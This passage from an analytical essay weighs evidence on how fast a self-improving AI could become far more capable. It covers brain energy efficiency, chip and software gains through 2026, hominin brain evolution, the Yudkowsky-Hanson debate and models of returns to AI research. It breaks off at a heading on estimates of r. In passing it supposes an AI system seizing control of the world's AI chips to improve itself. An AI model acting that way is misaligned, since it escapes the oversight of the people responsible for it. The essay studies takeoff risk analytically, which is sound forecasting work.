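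Brains and chips also consist mostly of wiring. Cannell pictures a wire as a row of segments about a nanometre long, each of which copies the bit to the next at a cost of 0.1 to 1 electronvolts. A millimetre of wire has a million segments, so sending one bit along it takes roughly 10 to 100 femtojoules, which is about what real chips use. The brain has around a million kilometres of axons and other fibres, or 10^18 nanometres. If they carry 10 bits a second on average, at 10^−19 joules per bit per nanometre, the minimum power is

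10^18 × 10 × 10^−19 = 1 watt

Synapses also need energy. Cannell compares a synapse to a device that stores a number, multiplies incoming signals by it and adjusts it during learning. If the device works by counting charged particles, it needs about 100,000 of them for eight bits of precision, because random fluctuations would make a smaller count too inexact. At 10^14 to 10^15 synaptic events a second, this takes 0.1 to 1 watt, which brings the total to 1.1 to 2 watts. A 20-watt brain uses 10 to 18 times that, rather than several million times.

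The slowness of neurons fits the same account. Cannell estimates that an efficient artificial brain running at a neuron's top speed of about 1,000 steps a second would need 10 watts, so one running a million times faster would need 10 megawatts. A slow brain can use its limited energy to run an enormous memory, with every synapse processing information where it is stored.

Cannell therefore places the brain near a Pareto frontier, where a designer cannot improve one quality, such as speed, without giving up some of another, such as energy efficiency. The claim covers practical computers of about 10 watts, and it does not rule out a machine more intelligent than a person.

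In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), Cannell applies this to an AI system that goes from one person's ability to a whole civilisation's within days or hours, and calls such a takeoff "possible but unlikely". Computing resources, hardware efficiency or software efficiency would have to improve by many powers of ten. New chips take months or years to make, and Cannell doubts that tiny machines could build better computers than cells do.

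That leaves existing chips. In 2023 Cannell counted fewer than a million high-end AI chips in the world, which together could do about 10^26 operations a day. Training a human-level system might take between 10^24 and 10^26 operations, and each further level of ability perhaps ten times more. If human level takes 10^26, the first step beyond it would take all of those chips about 12 days. If it takes 10^24, an AI system that somehow controlled them all could take two steps in under two days, but the third would take about 12 days. Cannell's doubts therefore depend on how much compute human-level AI needs, as well as on the physics of brains.

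### Does moving information have a minimum cost?

The pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil disputes Cannell's physics in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023). A reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, but a computer can in principle recover most of that energy when it erases the bit, so only kT ln 2 has to become heat. Multiplication also doesn't have to use a crowd of charged particles. Multiplying two eight-bit numbers digitally requires a minimum energy below 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 in Cannell's estimate. Moving information doesn't have to use energy either, since a hard drive drifting through space can carry its data any distance without using any.

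Cannell replied that these savings require reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, and that hardly anyone is trying to build them. Wolpert supports this point in Open Philanthropy's notes, reporting that most statistical physicists regard reversible computing as a non-starter. But this is an engineering obstacle rather than a thermodynamic limit, so an AI system good enough to redesign its own hardware might overcome it. Cannell agreed to speak of limits on "conventional computation" in future.

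Yudkowsky raised a different doubt in the discussion under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023). About 10,000 transmitter molecules carry each signal across a synapse, and thousands of ions cross the membrane along the way. He questioned whether such a redundant process could be close to efficient. Cannell answered that a synapse gets its precision from the large number of particles. That is plausible, but eight bits of precision may be too many, since Cannell also cites measurements of about five. The number of particles needed rises roughly fourfold with each bit, so five-bit synapses could work with about 1/64 as many.

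Even so, lowering the synapse estimate barely changes the total, because at 10^14 events a second, wiring accounts for about nine-tenths of it. The argument therefore depends mainly on the one-watt estimate for wiring.

Byrnes examined the wiring estimate in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023). A chip sends a bit by raising or lowering the voltage of a whole wire, which does not copy the bit from one nanometre to the next. An ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, whereas a signal of about 0.7 millivolts would be enough to stand out from the noise in a wire. Chips use the higher voltage for both. The energy lost in a wire rises with the square of the voltage, so they lose

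(500 ÷ 0.7)² ≈ 500,000

times as much as they need to. Engineers could avoid this with tiny voltage converters or with switches that respond to weaker signals. Researchers have built some laboratory prototypes, but Byrnes isn't counting on factories being able to make them by the billion. He calls a millionfold reduction very hard but not impossible.

Byrnes also explains why Cannell's figure matches real chips even if the reasoning behind it is wrong. Using the standard formula for the energy needed to charge a wire to 500 millivolts, he gets about 10 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, which is within Cannell's range. The match is therefore a coincidence that results from the voltage transistors happen to need.

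*Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) describes a participant's counterexample, an ordinary coaxial cable. A 100-metre cable that receives one watt loses 0.906 watts as heat and could carry about 160 billion bits a second. It therefore uses 0.05 to 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, nearly 200 times less than Cannell's lower figure. Cannell answered that the segments should be longer in a thick wire, but that makes the limit depend on the type of wire, so it is not a general law. The contest's organiser, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view and ended up "much more skeptical".

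However, the cable is more than two centimetres thick, and a million kilometres of it would not fit into a skull or onto a chip. This illustrates that Cannell's trade-offs between energy, size and speed are real. But they describe current ways of building computers and don't settle how much better other ways could be.

### Would a smaller brain overheat?

Shorter wires would save energy, so why not make the brain smaller? Cannell's answer is heat. Spreading 10 watts over 0.01 square metres gives 1,000 watts per square metre. An object that lost heat only by radiating it would then reach

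(1,000 ÷ 5.67 × 10^−8)^(1/4) ≈ 364 kelvins

or 91°C. At a tenth of the width and the same power, it would exceed 1,100 kelvins.

This calculation uses too small an area. A sphere with the volume of a human brain has a surface of about 0.06 square metres, and if it radiated into empty space, 10 watts would keep it at about 234 kelvins, well below freezing.

A commenter on Cannell's work made the more basic objection that the relevant law is the one for conduction, because brains pass their heat to blood and chips pass theirs to a heat sink. Under that law, heat flow depends on the temperature difference and the distance. Halving a brain's width halves the length of its wires and so, if wiring uses most of the energy, roughly halves the heat it produces. The surface shrinks to a quarter, but the heat has half as far to travel, so at the same temperature difference each square centimetre passes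 twice as much. The smaller brain therefore sheds half as much heat, which is about what it produces, and its temperature stays the same.

Cannell replied that synapses would use as much energy as before, and that a given amount of coolant can remove only so much heat. Both points are fair, and the need for cooling probably makes it hard for animals to have smaller, denser brains. But engineers can use a coolant colder than blood. The brain is at most about 2.5°C warmer than its blood, and liquid nitrogen would make the difference about a hundred times as large, although producing it takes energy. Cannell accepts that cold coolant is an option for computers and does not treat the temperature estimate as central to the argument.

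### Efficient at what?

Even if Cannell is right about the brain, machines may not need to match its efficiency to surpass it. A commenter called Vaniver, replying to *Brain Efficiency*, points out that birds fly very efficiently for each calorie they eat, but aeroplanes became faster without matching that efficiency, because fuel is cheap. Electricity is cheap too. Byrnes notes that a machine as capable as a person would cost less than the minimum wage to power even if it used a thousand times as much energy as a brain. That would be about 20 kilowatts, which costs $1.20 an hour at $60 per megawatt-hour.

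Cannell largely accepts this for early human-level systems. He estimated that each would need about one kilowatt, or $2,000 a year for power and cooling. He adds that energy would still limit their number, since all the world's power could run at most about 250 million machines if each used 20 kilowatts. But even a small fraction of that number could do a great deal of research.

Another commenter, habryka, argues that a superintelligence could also build a brain the size of a factory. Cannell's physical argument does not rule this out, because a design can be on the Pareto frontier for 10 watts and still be much less capable than a good design for 10 megawatts. The Landauer limit applies to any AI system that erases information, but the 10-watt budget is specific to biology. The efficiency argument therefore bears mainly on the speed of an intelligence explosion, because a self-improving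 system has to wait for more chips and power if better designs are scarce.

### Hardware efficiency and software efficiency

The Landauer limit restricts hardware efficiency (calculations per joule) but not software efficiency (useful work per calculation). A calculator and a chess computer could use identical chips at the physical limit, and either could still be running an inefficient program.

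*Brain Efficiency* leaves aside how well the methods people learn suit their tasks, and grants that brains are probably inefficient at jobs such as multiplying large numbers. Cannell's arguments about software are less quantitative. One is that evolution optimised the brain's wiring and learning rules over the same period as its components. Another is that people recognise objects in 0.1 to 1 second, which allows only about 10 to 100 steps of 10 milliseconds, so their visual circuits must be close to the shortest possible. Artificial networks trained on natural images also develop early layers much like those in the visual cortex. Since evolution and engineers found similar solutions, Cannell considers it unlikely that a vastly better one remains.

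He compares this with video games, whose programmers usually needed only a few years to get the most out of each new machine. No programmer, however clever, will run a modern game engine on a 1970s Atari console.

The convergence between brains and networks is evidence that the brain is close to the best design, but evolution could only find methods that suit slow, parallel neurons. A commenter gives the example of an image-processing method that needs far fewer calculations but must do 1,000 of them in sequence. At 10 milliseconds each, a brain would take ten seconds to recognise a lion, while a chip could finish in a tiny fraction of a second. Cannell objects that strictly sequential programs leave most of a chip's billions of transistors idle. That is a good reason to expect highly parallel AI, but it doesn't show that the best program for a chip takes as few sequential steps as a brain.

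Critics also argue that if John von Neumann or Albert Einstein achieved far more than an average scientist on about the same 20 watts, most brains must be well short of what their hardware allows. Cannell replies that fame exaggerates differences in ability, that early and intense practice explains part of them, and that of the roughly 100 billion people who have lived, none has been ten times as able as von Neumann. The last point suggests a ceiling for brains built from human genes and trained in one lifetime, but it is weak evidence about other designs. Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), still takes seriously the possibility that a small team's new method could produce a sudden jump in AI capability.

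### Chips and software since the debate

Cannell predicted in 2023 that AI chips would end up calculating with about four bits per number, much as synapses seem to, and chips have since moved in that direction. Nvidia's A100 chip, from 2020, is rated at 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second on 400 watts, and its B200, widely available from 2025, at 2,250 trillion on 1,000 watts, so 16-bit operations per joule nearly tripled. Using four-bit numbers makes the B200 another four times as efficient, so the lower precision contributed more than the better hardware.

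With four-bit numbers, the B200 chip uses about 2.2 × 10^−13 joules to multiply two numbers and add the result to a total. A brain with 10^14 synaptic events a second uses 2 × 10^−13 joules per event, so by this measure the chip is about as efficient as the brain. But the chip's figure assumes peak performance, and a brain saves work by calculating only where a spike arrives. Cannell thinks 10^14 synaptic events may be worth 10^16 ordinary chip operations, in which case the brain would still be about 55 times as efficient.

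None of this shows where hardware progress will end. Cannell estimated that the chips of 2021 were within a factor of 10 to 100 of the practical limit. If chips improve by 40 percent a year, as Epoch AI estimates, they would reach that limit between about 2028 and 2035, so both sides would expect progress to have continued until now.

Software has probably improved more than hardware. If the compute needed for a given performance kept halving every eight months, it fell about 45-fold between April 2023 and December 2026, while chips improving at 40 percent a year became 3.4 times as energy-efficient. Cannell expected gradual progress and allowed for a software gain of perhaps a few powers of ten, much of which he thought developers would need just to reach powerful AI. A 45-fold gain over more than three years fits that expectation. But it also means that software can improve quickly without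 more efficient hardware, and several more gains of the same size would be hard to reconcile with the claim that the brain's software is near the best possible.

Of Cannell's arguments, the one about the limit on available chips has held up worst. A one-gigawatt site like the one Meta planned for 2026 can power about 500,000 B200s, at two kilowatts each including servers and cooling. Together they can do about 10^26 16-bit operations a day at peak, as many as Cannell estimated for all the high-end AI chips in the world in 2023. Cannell also listed breakthroughs in training across distant sites as a sign that a fast takeoff was becoming more plausible, and methods such as DiLoCo have since made such training much easier. Most of this growth in compute came from spending more on chips and electricity, which AI companies could have done even if no computer could ever be more efficient than a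 brain.

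## What does hominin brain growth say about the returns on further improvement?

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky argues that hominin brains would not have grown for as long as they did if each addition to intelligence had been much harder than the last. He therefore expects an AI system that can improve itself to gain a great deal from doing so. Pessimists about self-improving AI instead emphasise that brains eventually stopped growing.

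### Why better brains could have become smaller

An animal divides its energy among its organs. If a little more energy would raise fitness more in the immune system than in the brain, selection tends to shift energy to the immune system, until the last unit each receives raises fitness equally. Yudkowsky imagines an animal in this balance whose brain uses 20 percent of its energy. A mutation then improves the brain's algorithms (how its circuits process information), so the brain can do the same work on 19 percent.

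Hominin brains grew, and Yudkowsky concludes that extra tissue still added ability and that extra ability still added offspring. If further ability had stopped being useful, brains should have shrunk as they became more efficient. Yudkowsky compares this to someone whose rooms are already bright enough, and who uses more efficient bulbs to cut the bill. A hominin who could already outwit deer would likewise have done better with a smaller brain that needed less food. Brains should also have shrunk if extra neurons no longer added much ability, for instance because one part of the brain scaled badly and held back the rest. The growth that occurred instead resembles the Jevons paradox in economics, in which people may use so much more lighting when it gets cheaper that they spend more in total.

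But both returns can fall considerably while brains keep growing. Suppose a brain of size B with algorithms of efficiency A has effective size E = A × B, and each unit of tissue lowers fitness by c. Selection enlarges the brain until the benefit to fitness from another unit would be less than c. The resulting brain size depends on how fitness rises with effective size.

| Fitness benefit | Brain's share of energy after the mutation | What would triple the brain |
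|---|---|---|
| Constant above a certain E | 19% | Neither better algorithms nor cheaper tissue |
| Rises with log E | 20% | Tissue costs falling by two-thirds |
| Rises with √E | 21% | Algorithms three times as efficient, or costs falling by 42% |

Hominin brain growth rules out the first row, but it rules out the second only if better algorithms caused the growth. This matters because Yudkowsky attributes a belief in logarithmic returns, where an amount of work w produces a gain of only log(w), to people who expect self-improvement to fizzle out.

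Brain tissue may well have become easier to support. If foraging yields rose from the 237 kcal per hour of an ape's diet to the 500 that Cornélio and colleagues considered, each unit of brain would require 53 percent less foraging time. If foraging time were the only drawback of a larger brain, brains would double in the logarithmic case and more than quadruple in the square-root case, with no change in their algorithms.

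Yudkowsky gives algorithms most of the credit because organs can change size quickly under strong selection. If enlarging an australopith's brain were enough to make a human, he argues, evolution should have done it much sooner. But if food limited brain size, enlargement had to wait for a better diet. Algorithms probably did improve, since *H. floresiensis* made sophisticated tools with a brain the size of an australopith's, but we can't tell from the record how much of the growth they caused.

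He has better grounds for rejecting the idea that every step in intelligence takes a hundred times as much hardware, since human brains are only about three times as large as australopith brains. But there is no agreed scale for judging whether the difference in ability between the two was one step or twenty.

Yudkowsky also concedes that selection for larger brains cannot have been strong recently. He thinks it plausible that the returns have levelled off so much that more efficient algorithms now make the brain smaller. Either the cognitive return or the fitness return would then have dropped, without people becoming less intelligent. This fits quite well with the shrinking of skulls in Europe and the rise in genetic scores for test performance in West Eurasia, unless poor nutrition explains the smaller skulls.

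### What the spread of mutations shows

A new mutation starts in one individual, who may die childless however useful the mutation is. Suppose that carriers have on average 1 + s times as many offspring as others, in a population of N. Then, approximately,

chance of spreading to everyone = 2s

generations needed = 2 ln(N) ÷ s

Yudkowsky gives the example of a 3 percent advantage in a population of 500,000. The mutation has a 6 percent chance of spreading, and takes 2 × 13.1 ÷ 0.03 ≈ 875 generations to do so. At 25 years per generation, smaller advantages give these figures:

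| Advantage (s) | Chance of spreading | Generations | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 875 | 22,000 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,600 | 66,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 26,000 | 660,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 262,000 | 6.6 million |

A mutation in the last row would take more than twice as long to spread as hominin brains took to triple. Falling returns would also have reduced the number of mutations that spread. If useful mutations kept arising at the same rate but their advantage fell to a tenth, only a tenth as many would spread, and growth would slow about tenfold. But Püschel and colleagues found that brains grew faster within later species. Yudkowsky argues that we can't assume a small difference in ability between humans and chimpanzees, a large amount of selection and steeply falling returns on each mutation all at once, because then hardly any evolution would have happened.

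However, the advantage s is the benefit of a larger brain minus its costs. If food became easier to get, s could stay constant while the benefit fell.

A more serious problem is that brain size doesn't have to wait for new mutations. It depends on a large number of existing variants, and selection can make many of them slightly more common at once. Animal breeders predict the result with a simple formula:

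change per generation = heritability × (average of parents − average of everyone)

where parents count in proportion to their offspring. Hawks's estimate that brains grew by 70 cm³ per 100,000 years amounts to 0.0175 cm³ per generation. If heritability is 0.5, the parents' average has to exceed everyone's by only 0.035 cm³. With a standard deviation of about 155 cm³, a person whose brain was 155 cm³ larger than average would need only about 0.02 percent more children.

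Selection for larger brains was therefore either very weak or frequently reversed. We would expect this if brain size stayed close to an optimum that slowly rose. In that case, the growth seen in fossils mostly reflects how fast the optimum rose, perhaps because of diet, and is weak evidence of how hard improvements were to find.

The formulas for new mutations are more relevant to changes in the brain's organisation, where the order of changes can matter. Suppose that mutation B helps only carriers of mutation A, and that C helps only carriers of both. Selection cannot spread B much until A is common, or C until both A and B are common. Three independent mutations, each with a 3 percent advantage, can all spread within about 875 generations. If each can start spreading only after the previous one has finished, they take 2,625 generations, or about 66,000 years. Three million years is long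 enough for about 137 such steps in a row, or roughly twice as many if each can begin once half the population carries the previous mutation.

Yudkowsky thinks this is why human brains still look like enlarged chimpanzee brains, even though hominins probably relied on their brains to compete more than most animals do. If he is right, a fairly short chain of dependent changes separates an ape's mind from a human's. This is mildly encouraging for anyone trying to build better minds, especially since engineers can make changes A, B and C at the same time.

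### Did ability itself stay easy to add?

Successive mutations could have kept giving the same reproductive advantage even if each added less ability than the last. In the invented example from earlier, ten extra cubic centimetres added two points of ability, and each point led to 0.6 percent more offspring, a gain of 1.2 percent. If the same amount of tissue later added only half a point, but each point now led to 2.4 percent more offspring, the gain would still be 1.2 percent. Natural selection would have favoured the extra tissue just as strongly, even though the cognitive return had fallen by three-quarters.

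The weakest point in the inference from brain growth to AI is probably that the fitness return on greater intelligence may have risen enough to hide a falling cognitive return. Yudkowsky accepts this possibility for runaway sexual selection, in which everyone wants the cleverest available mate and a slight edge brings many more offspring. Ordinary rivalry could have the same effect, because someone who can outwit the neighbours gains a lot even if the difference is tiny. That edge probably became more valuable as hominins came to depend on their brains. An AI system trying to solve a research problem gets no comparable bonus for being slightly better than its rivals.

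Yudkowsky also takes the absence of competitors as evidence that each improvement was not much harder than the last. If it had been, chimpanzees should have had time to start catching up while hominins evolved through the difficult later steps. He contrasts this with poison, which millions of species have, though none has far better poison than all the rest. But our ancestors did have close competitors, including the Neanderthals, whose brains were as large as ours. Chimpanzees may have failed to catch up because extra intelligence was worth less to them.

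*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) provides some support for that last explanation. Klotz argues that the value of general intelligence depends on the environment, and that a large brain is wasteful where conditions are stable. Horseshoe crabs have lasted over 450 million years without one. Species that survived mass extinctions tended to have small bodies and broad diets. Klotz also cites a study in which birds with larger brains were less likely to die, and another in which mammals with larger brains faced a higher risk of extinction because they reproduce slowly.

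Natural selection favours a trait that helps individuals leave more offspring, even if the trait eventually makes the species more likely to die out. Klotz's evidence helps explain why so few lineages evolved high intelligence, but a low or negative survival value would not show that intelligence was hard to add. Klotz's main worry, that humans can now destroy themselves with nuclear weapons or engineered diseases, even suggests that changes in one ape lineage added an enormous amount of ability.

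Miles offers an extreme version of the idea that the fitness return fell. He argues that natural selection had nothing left to act on once language and shared ideas let people live in groups far larger than a family, so any intelligent species must stop at about our level. The change in genetic scores over the past 10,000 years counts against a complete halt, and selection continues wherever people with different genes have different numbers of children. Even if Miles were right about living things, his ceiling would not apply to AI systems, which developers improve because customers pay for better ones.

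We can infer even less about returns from brain growth if selection did not cause it. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with no effect on fitness has a one-in-a-million chance of spreading to the whole population by luck. Pure drift seems unlikely for an organ that uses so much energy, since selection would almost always eliminate a mutation that lowered fitness by even 0.1 percent on balance. But the drift and stasis that Hubbe and Harvati favour are consistent with a brain near its best size, which grew when food or another constraint allowed. In that case, Yudkowsky's argument shows only that larger brains were worth having once that constraint eased.

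If brain growth was a by-product of direct selection on fertility, as in González-Forero's model, the advantage of each mutation is weak evidence about intelligence. But brains reach human size in that model only if the returns on learning diminish weakly, which supports Yudkowsky's more modest claim that returns did not collapse on the way to human intelligence.

Observer selection could also mislead us, because nobody can study brain evolution on planets where intelligence never evolved. In 2012 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined how much this might hide. Yudkowsky illustrates a central result with people who have five hours to pick five locks, each of which usually takes much longer. The few who succeed spend, on average, about as long on an easier lock as on a harder one, so their times don't reveal which lock was hardest. Similarly, if evolution had to take several very improbable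 steps, those steps should be spread roughly evenly over the history of planets with observers.

With four such steps in four billion years, the gaps would average about 800 million years, and the chance of one falling in a particular three-million-year period would be well under 1 percent. So the change from australopith to human probably wasn't far harder than it looks, though the origin of life or of complex cells might have been.

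### From outside selection to self-improvement

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects arguments that Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson exchanged, mostly in 2008. Yudkowsky's case for an intelligence explosion depends on a difference between evolution and self-improvement. Natural selection made hominins more intelligent, but their intelligence did not make natural selection work faster. Humans later invented writing and science, but have not used them to redesign the brain. In each case, the process doing most of the improving stayed the same. An AI system that could redesign itself would improve that process too.

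Let W be the total effort put into improvement so far. Under natural selection, brains don't determine how fast W grows, whereas in a self-improving system W grows at a rate proportional to the system's current ability.

| Ability depends on | With steady outside effort | When ability sets the effort |
|---|---|---|
| log W | Progress slows | Progress slows almost as much |
| √W | Progress slows | Ability rises at a steady rate |
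| W | Ability rises at a steady rate | Each doubling takes the same time |
| W² | Ability rises ever faster | Each doubling takes less time than the last |

Self-improvement thus speeds up progress in every row, though hardly at all in the first. If a round of improvement means a doubling of ability, an intelligence explosion requires the returns in the last row, or at least returns somewhat better than proportional. Yudkowsky thinks the hominin record suggests proportional or moderately better returns, and grants that increasing selection on brains could explain why they look better than proportional. Proportional returns would produce exponential growth, which could be fast or quite slow, depending on how long each doubling takes.

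We can't tell from the fossils how much the pace of brain growth depended on the returns on each improvement and how much on the delay before the next. One of Yudkowsky's own examples, the first nuclear reactor, shows how much the delay matters. Each generation of neutrons was 1.0006 times as large as the last, and the total doubled every two minutes. It doubled that slowly only because a few of the neutrons emerged late. If all of them had emerged at once, the same multiplication would have doubled the total every tenth of a second. Training runs and safety checks delay AI research in a similar way, so even a system with good returns could improve slowly.

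The argument also assumes that hominin evolution is evidence of how difficulty changes for engineers. Yudkowsky expects engineering to be easier throughout, since engineers can plan. Animals hardly ever evolved freely rotating wheels, for example, because the intermediate forms are useless. He adds that evolution took far longer to produce *H. erectus* from scratch than to get from there to *H. sapiens*. If engineers needed eighty years to build an AI system equivalent to *H. erectus*, he would be astonished to see them take another ninety to reach the equivalent of *H. sapiens*.

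AI has not followed the path from apes to people, however. Language models learned to write essays and computer programs without first acquiring the physical skills of a mouse, so we can't place them at a particular point on that path. The evolutionary record also ends with humans, whereas an intelligence explosion depends on the returns beyond human ability. Yudkowsky replies that we know of no reason for improvement to become much harder just above our level. That is reasonable, but it relies on the absence of a known obstacle rather than on measured returns.

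Hanson objects to Yudkowsky's use of history. According to Kaj Sotala's summary in the same book, he doubts that selection on brains was constant, since a changing process could also produce smooth growth. He also argues that feedback is not new, and that earlier feedback has not let one group take over the world. For example, a larger population produces more inventors, and cheaper transport lets industries grow, which can make further improvements worthwhile.

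Hanson's favourite example is Douglas Engelbart, whose team invented the computer mouse and demonstrated video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart wanted to use computer tools to build better tools, and understood earlier than almost anyone what those tools would be like. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s, and its tools had not made the team radically more productive. Hanson concludes that useful tools require thousands of small insights, usually from a large community.

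Yudkowsky answers that Engelbart's tools did not improve what mattered most to the team's performance, its members' brains. This is a good answer, but by the same reasoning an AI would have to improve whatever matters most to its own performance, which is a demanding condition. A system that writes code ten times as fast will not do research ten times as fast if it spends most of its time waiting for experiments.

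More hardware could help start the process. Yudkowsky notes that a $1 million innovation that improves everything a company does by 1 percent is a terrible investment for a $10 million company and a great one for a $1 billion company. Likewise, the more chips a developer runs, the more it gains from each improvement in software. He thinks something similar may have happened in hominins, with larger brains and better algorithms each making the other more valuable, but he sees no way to estimate how strong that effect was.

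### Did culture do most of the work?

Humans have achieved far more than chimpanzees partly because of better brains, and partly because there are billions of people who share what they know. Yudkowsky accepts that the more of the difference we attribute to numbers and communication, the less we can attribute to better brains. In Sotala's summary, Hanson thinks the main difference between humans and chimpanzees is that humans can save knowledge that used to disappear when its owner died. He then asks whether there is anything else we now keep losing that we could accumulate for a similar gain.

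Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, estimates how large the effect of culture could have been. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a twenty-year generation, while natural selection adjusts the genes once. If culture preserves just one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, it advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. The estimate treats one adjustment by a brain as equal to one generation of selection, and nobody knows how the two actually compare. But even if the estimate is a thousand times too high, culture would still be about a hundred times as fast.

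Pope infers that the sudden rise of humans does not predict a sudden rise in AI. In evolution, every animal went through billions of steps of learning and the results were lost when it died, so keeping even a little of what was learned could bring a huge gain. AI developers waste far less computing power, because they put most of it into training a few large models and can test a training method on small models first. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute.

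Pope nevertheless thinks that AI could advance very quickly if AI systems did AI research or sought out new data to learn from. He expects either to be less abrupt than the arrival of human culture, because neither would suddenly release a learning process many thousands of times as fast as the previous one. His argument is a strong objection to using human history to forecast sudden change, but a weaker one to Yudkowsky's claim about returns, since Pope also holds that the abilities of individual hominins rose smoothly as their brains became larger or more efficient.

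In an essay on the speed of AI progress, the AI researcher Paul Christiano gives another reason why AI might advance more steadily than hominins did. He argues that chimpanzees are bad at technology because selection never favoured being good at it. Passing on knowledge greatly helps a group over many generations, but it barely benefits the individual who does it, and evolution doesn't select for future benefits. AI developers, by contrast, reward usefulness at every stage, so they should produce moderately useful systems before extremely useful ones. In the terms used earlier, the ability to build a culture had a low fitness return for individuals until late in hominin evolution, even though its eventual effect was enormous.

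Richard Ngo questions this in the blog post *continuing the takeoffs debate*. Ngo gives a 45 percent chance to the explanation that best fits Christiano's view, which is that culture would have been useful to other animals but selection on individuals could not easily produce it. Language, for example, needs both a speaker and a listener who trusts the speaker. Ngo gives a 40 percent chance to the possibility that culture is not much use until an animal can copy skills accurately, and 15 percent to the possibility that the necessary abilities were too complex to evolve quickly.

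The second explanation has some simple mathematics behind it. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the skill passes through an average of

1 ÷ (1 − p)

learners before somebody gets it wrong. Raising p from 90 to 95 percent doubles the average from 10 to 20. A small improvement in learning could therefore produce a large improvement in culture. A commenter replies that some skills are much easier to copy than others, so the number of skills a species can keep may still rise gradually. Ngo agrees that the argument isn't conclusive. He also suggests that AI developers may spend long periods looking in the wrong direction, and then advance suddenly when they notice a simple change that they had missed.

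Computers copy a model's weights exactly, so AI systems have passed any threshold of this kind for what they learn in training. They are worse at keeping what they learn while doing a task. An AI agent that works out how to fix a program may lose that knowledge afterward, unless it leaves notes or developers train a later model on the result. A better way to combine the experience of millions of copies is a reasonable candidate for the remaining gain that Hanson asks about.

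Culture and brain growth may not be separate explanations. In Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich says that genes and culture have shaped each other for more than a million years, and that selection favoured the ability to learn from others. Once a group knows how to make tools and prepare foods that are hard to process, a child who learns well has more to gain. This would increase the fitness return on a larger brain even if the cognitive return stayed the same or fell. Yudkowsky's inference is then harder to draw, because some of the benefit of a better brain came from what other people had already worked out.

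### Progress after brains stopped growing

Klotz estimates that perhaps a few hundred thousand people were alive 70,000 years ago, compared with more than eight billion today. Most of that increase came after average brain size had stopped rising. People developed farming, writing, science and industry with brains no larger than those of ice-age hunters.

People kept becoming more capable after their brains stopped growing, which is a problem for the pessimistic argument even if the growth stopped because intelligence had become very hard to add. They stored knowledge outside their heads, divided up work and built machines to do what they could not. AI systems can use the same methods, and can start with much of what people have already written down.

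According to Hanson, the arrival of humans, farming and industry increased growth rates by similar amounts, and farming and industry did not depend on better brains. New ideas also spread more easily over time, so the first farmers and factory owners gained less of a lead over everyone else than the first humans had gained over other apes. He thinks this pattern could continue, so he expects many organisations to share in the gains from AI, even if the economy grows much faster.

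Yudkowsky replies that growth in population or production is a poor measure of improvement. A wolf that uses 10 percent more energy and hunts 20 percent better may replace other wolves, but the same supply of prey will support fewer wolves. He adds that people made the gains of farming and industry without being able to use them to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or improve the way they think at the lowest level. An AI system could use its gains to make all three kinds of improvement to itself, so he expects it to progress much faster than civilisation has.

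He admits that some of the largest gains may have been one-time events, such as the invention of language, which let people build on each other's thoughts. He responds that humans may be only slightly past the threshold of sharing knowledge, since they cannot transfer a skill directly from one brain to another or make a thousand copies of Einstein. He also describes the opposing possibility, that going from sharing no knowledge to sharing a little was worth far more than going from a little to nearly all of it could ever be.

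Human history cannot settle this question, because people have never improved their brains and their culture at the same time. It does give reason to doubt that one system working alone would outpace everyone else, since most human progress came from large numbers of people using each other's results. A single developer could reproduce some of that advantage by running a million copies of a model, but the copies would all have the same training and might miss the same ideas.

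## What has been measured about the limits on AI improving AI?

Researchers can estimate how much work people have put into AI software and how much the software has improved. Nobody can measure the effort that went into evolution's search for better brains, so fossils can't show how hard they were to find. To relate effort to improvement in AI, researchers use a model that economists had earlier applied to fields such as agriculture, drug development and computer hardware.

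### How effort turns into progress

Let S be software efficiency, the useful work an AI system does per calculation, and let E be research effort. The model is

growth rate of S ∝ E^λ × S^(−β)

The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers speed up progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some duplicate each other's work and others have to wait for results. The exponent β describes how much harder improvements become as software gets better. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two examples of easy gains that developers have already used up: deleting duplicated text from training data and balancing a model's size against the amount of data.

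Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling S lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to S and

growth rate of S ∝ S^(λ − β)

An intelligence explosion on fixed hardware requires growth to speed up, which happens only if λ is larger than β. Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is called the returns to software research. This ratio is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. In the earlier comparison of ability with total effort W, the cases √W, W and W² correspond to r values of 0.5, 1 and 2.

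With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2, and each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, an increase of about 7 percent. With β = 0.75, r is 0.8, and each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^−0.15, a cut of about 10 percent. The last row of the table assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency that Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

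| | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate after one doubling | 1.07 times | unchanged | 0.90 times |
| Growth rate after ten doublings | 2 times | unchanged | 0.35 times |
| Time for ten doublings | 34 months | 45 months | 75 months |

An r of 1.2 is therefore enough for an intelligence explosion, but a slow one, with the pace of progress taking almost three years to double. If r stayed at 1.2 forever, software efficiency would become infinite after about 67 months, so the model must stop being accurate before then. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

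### Estimates of r

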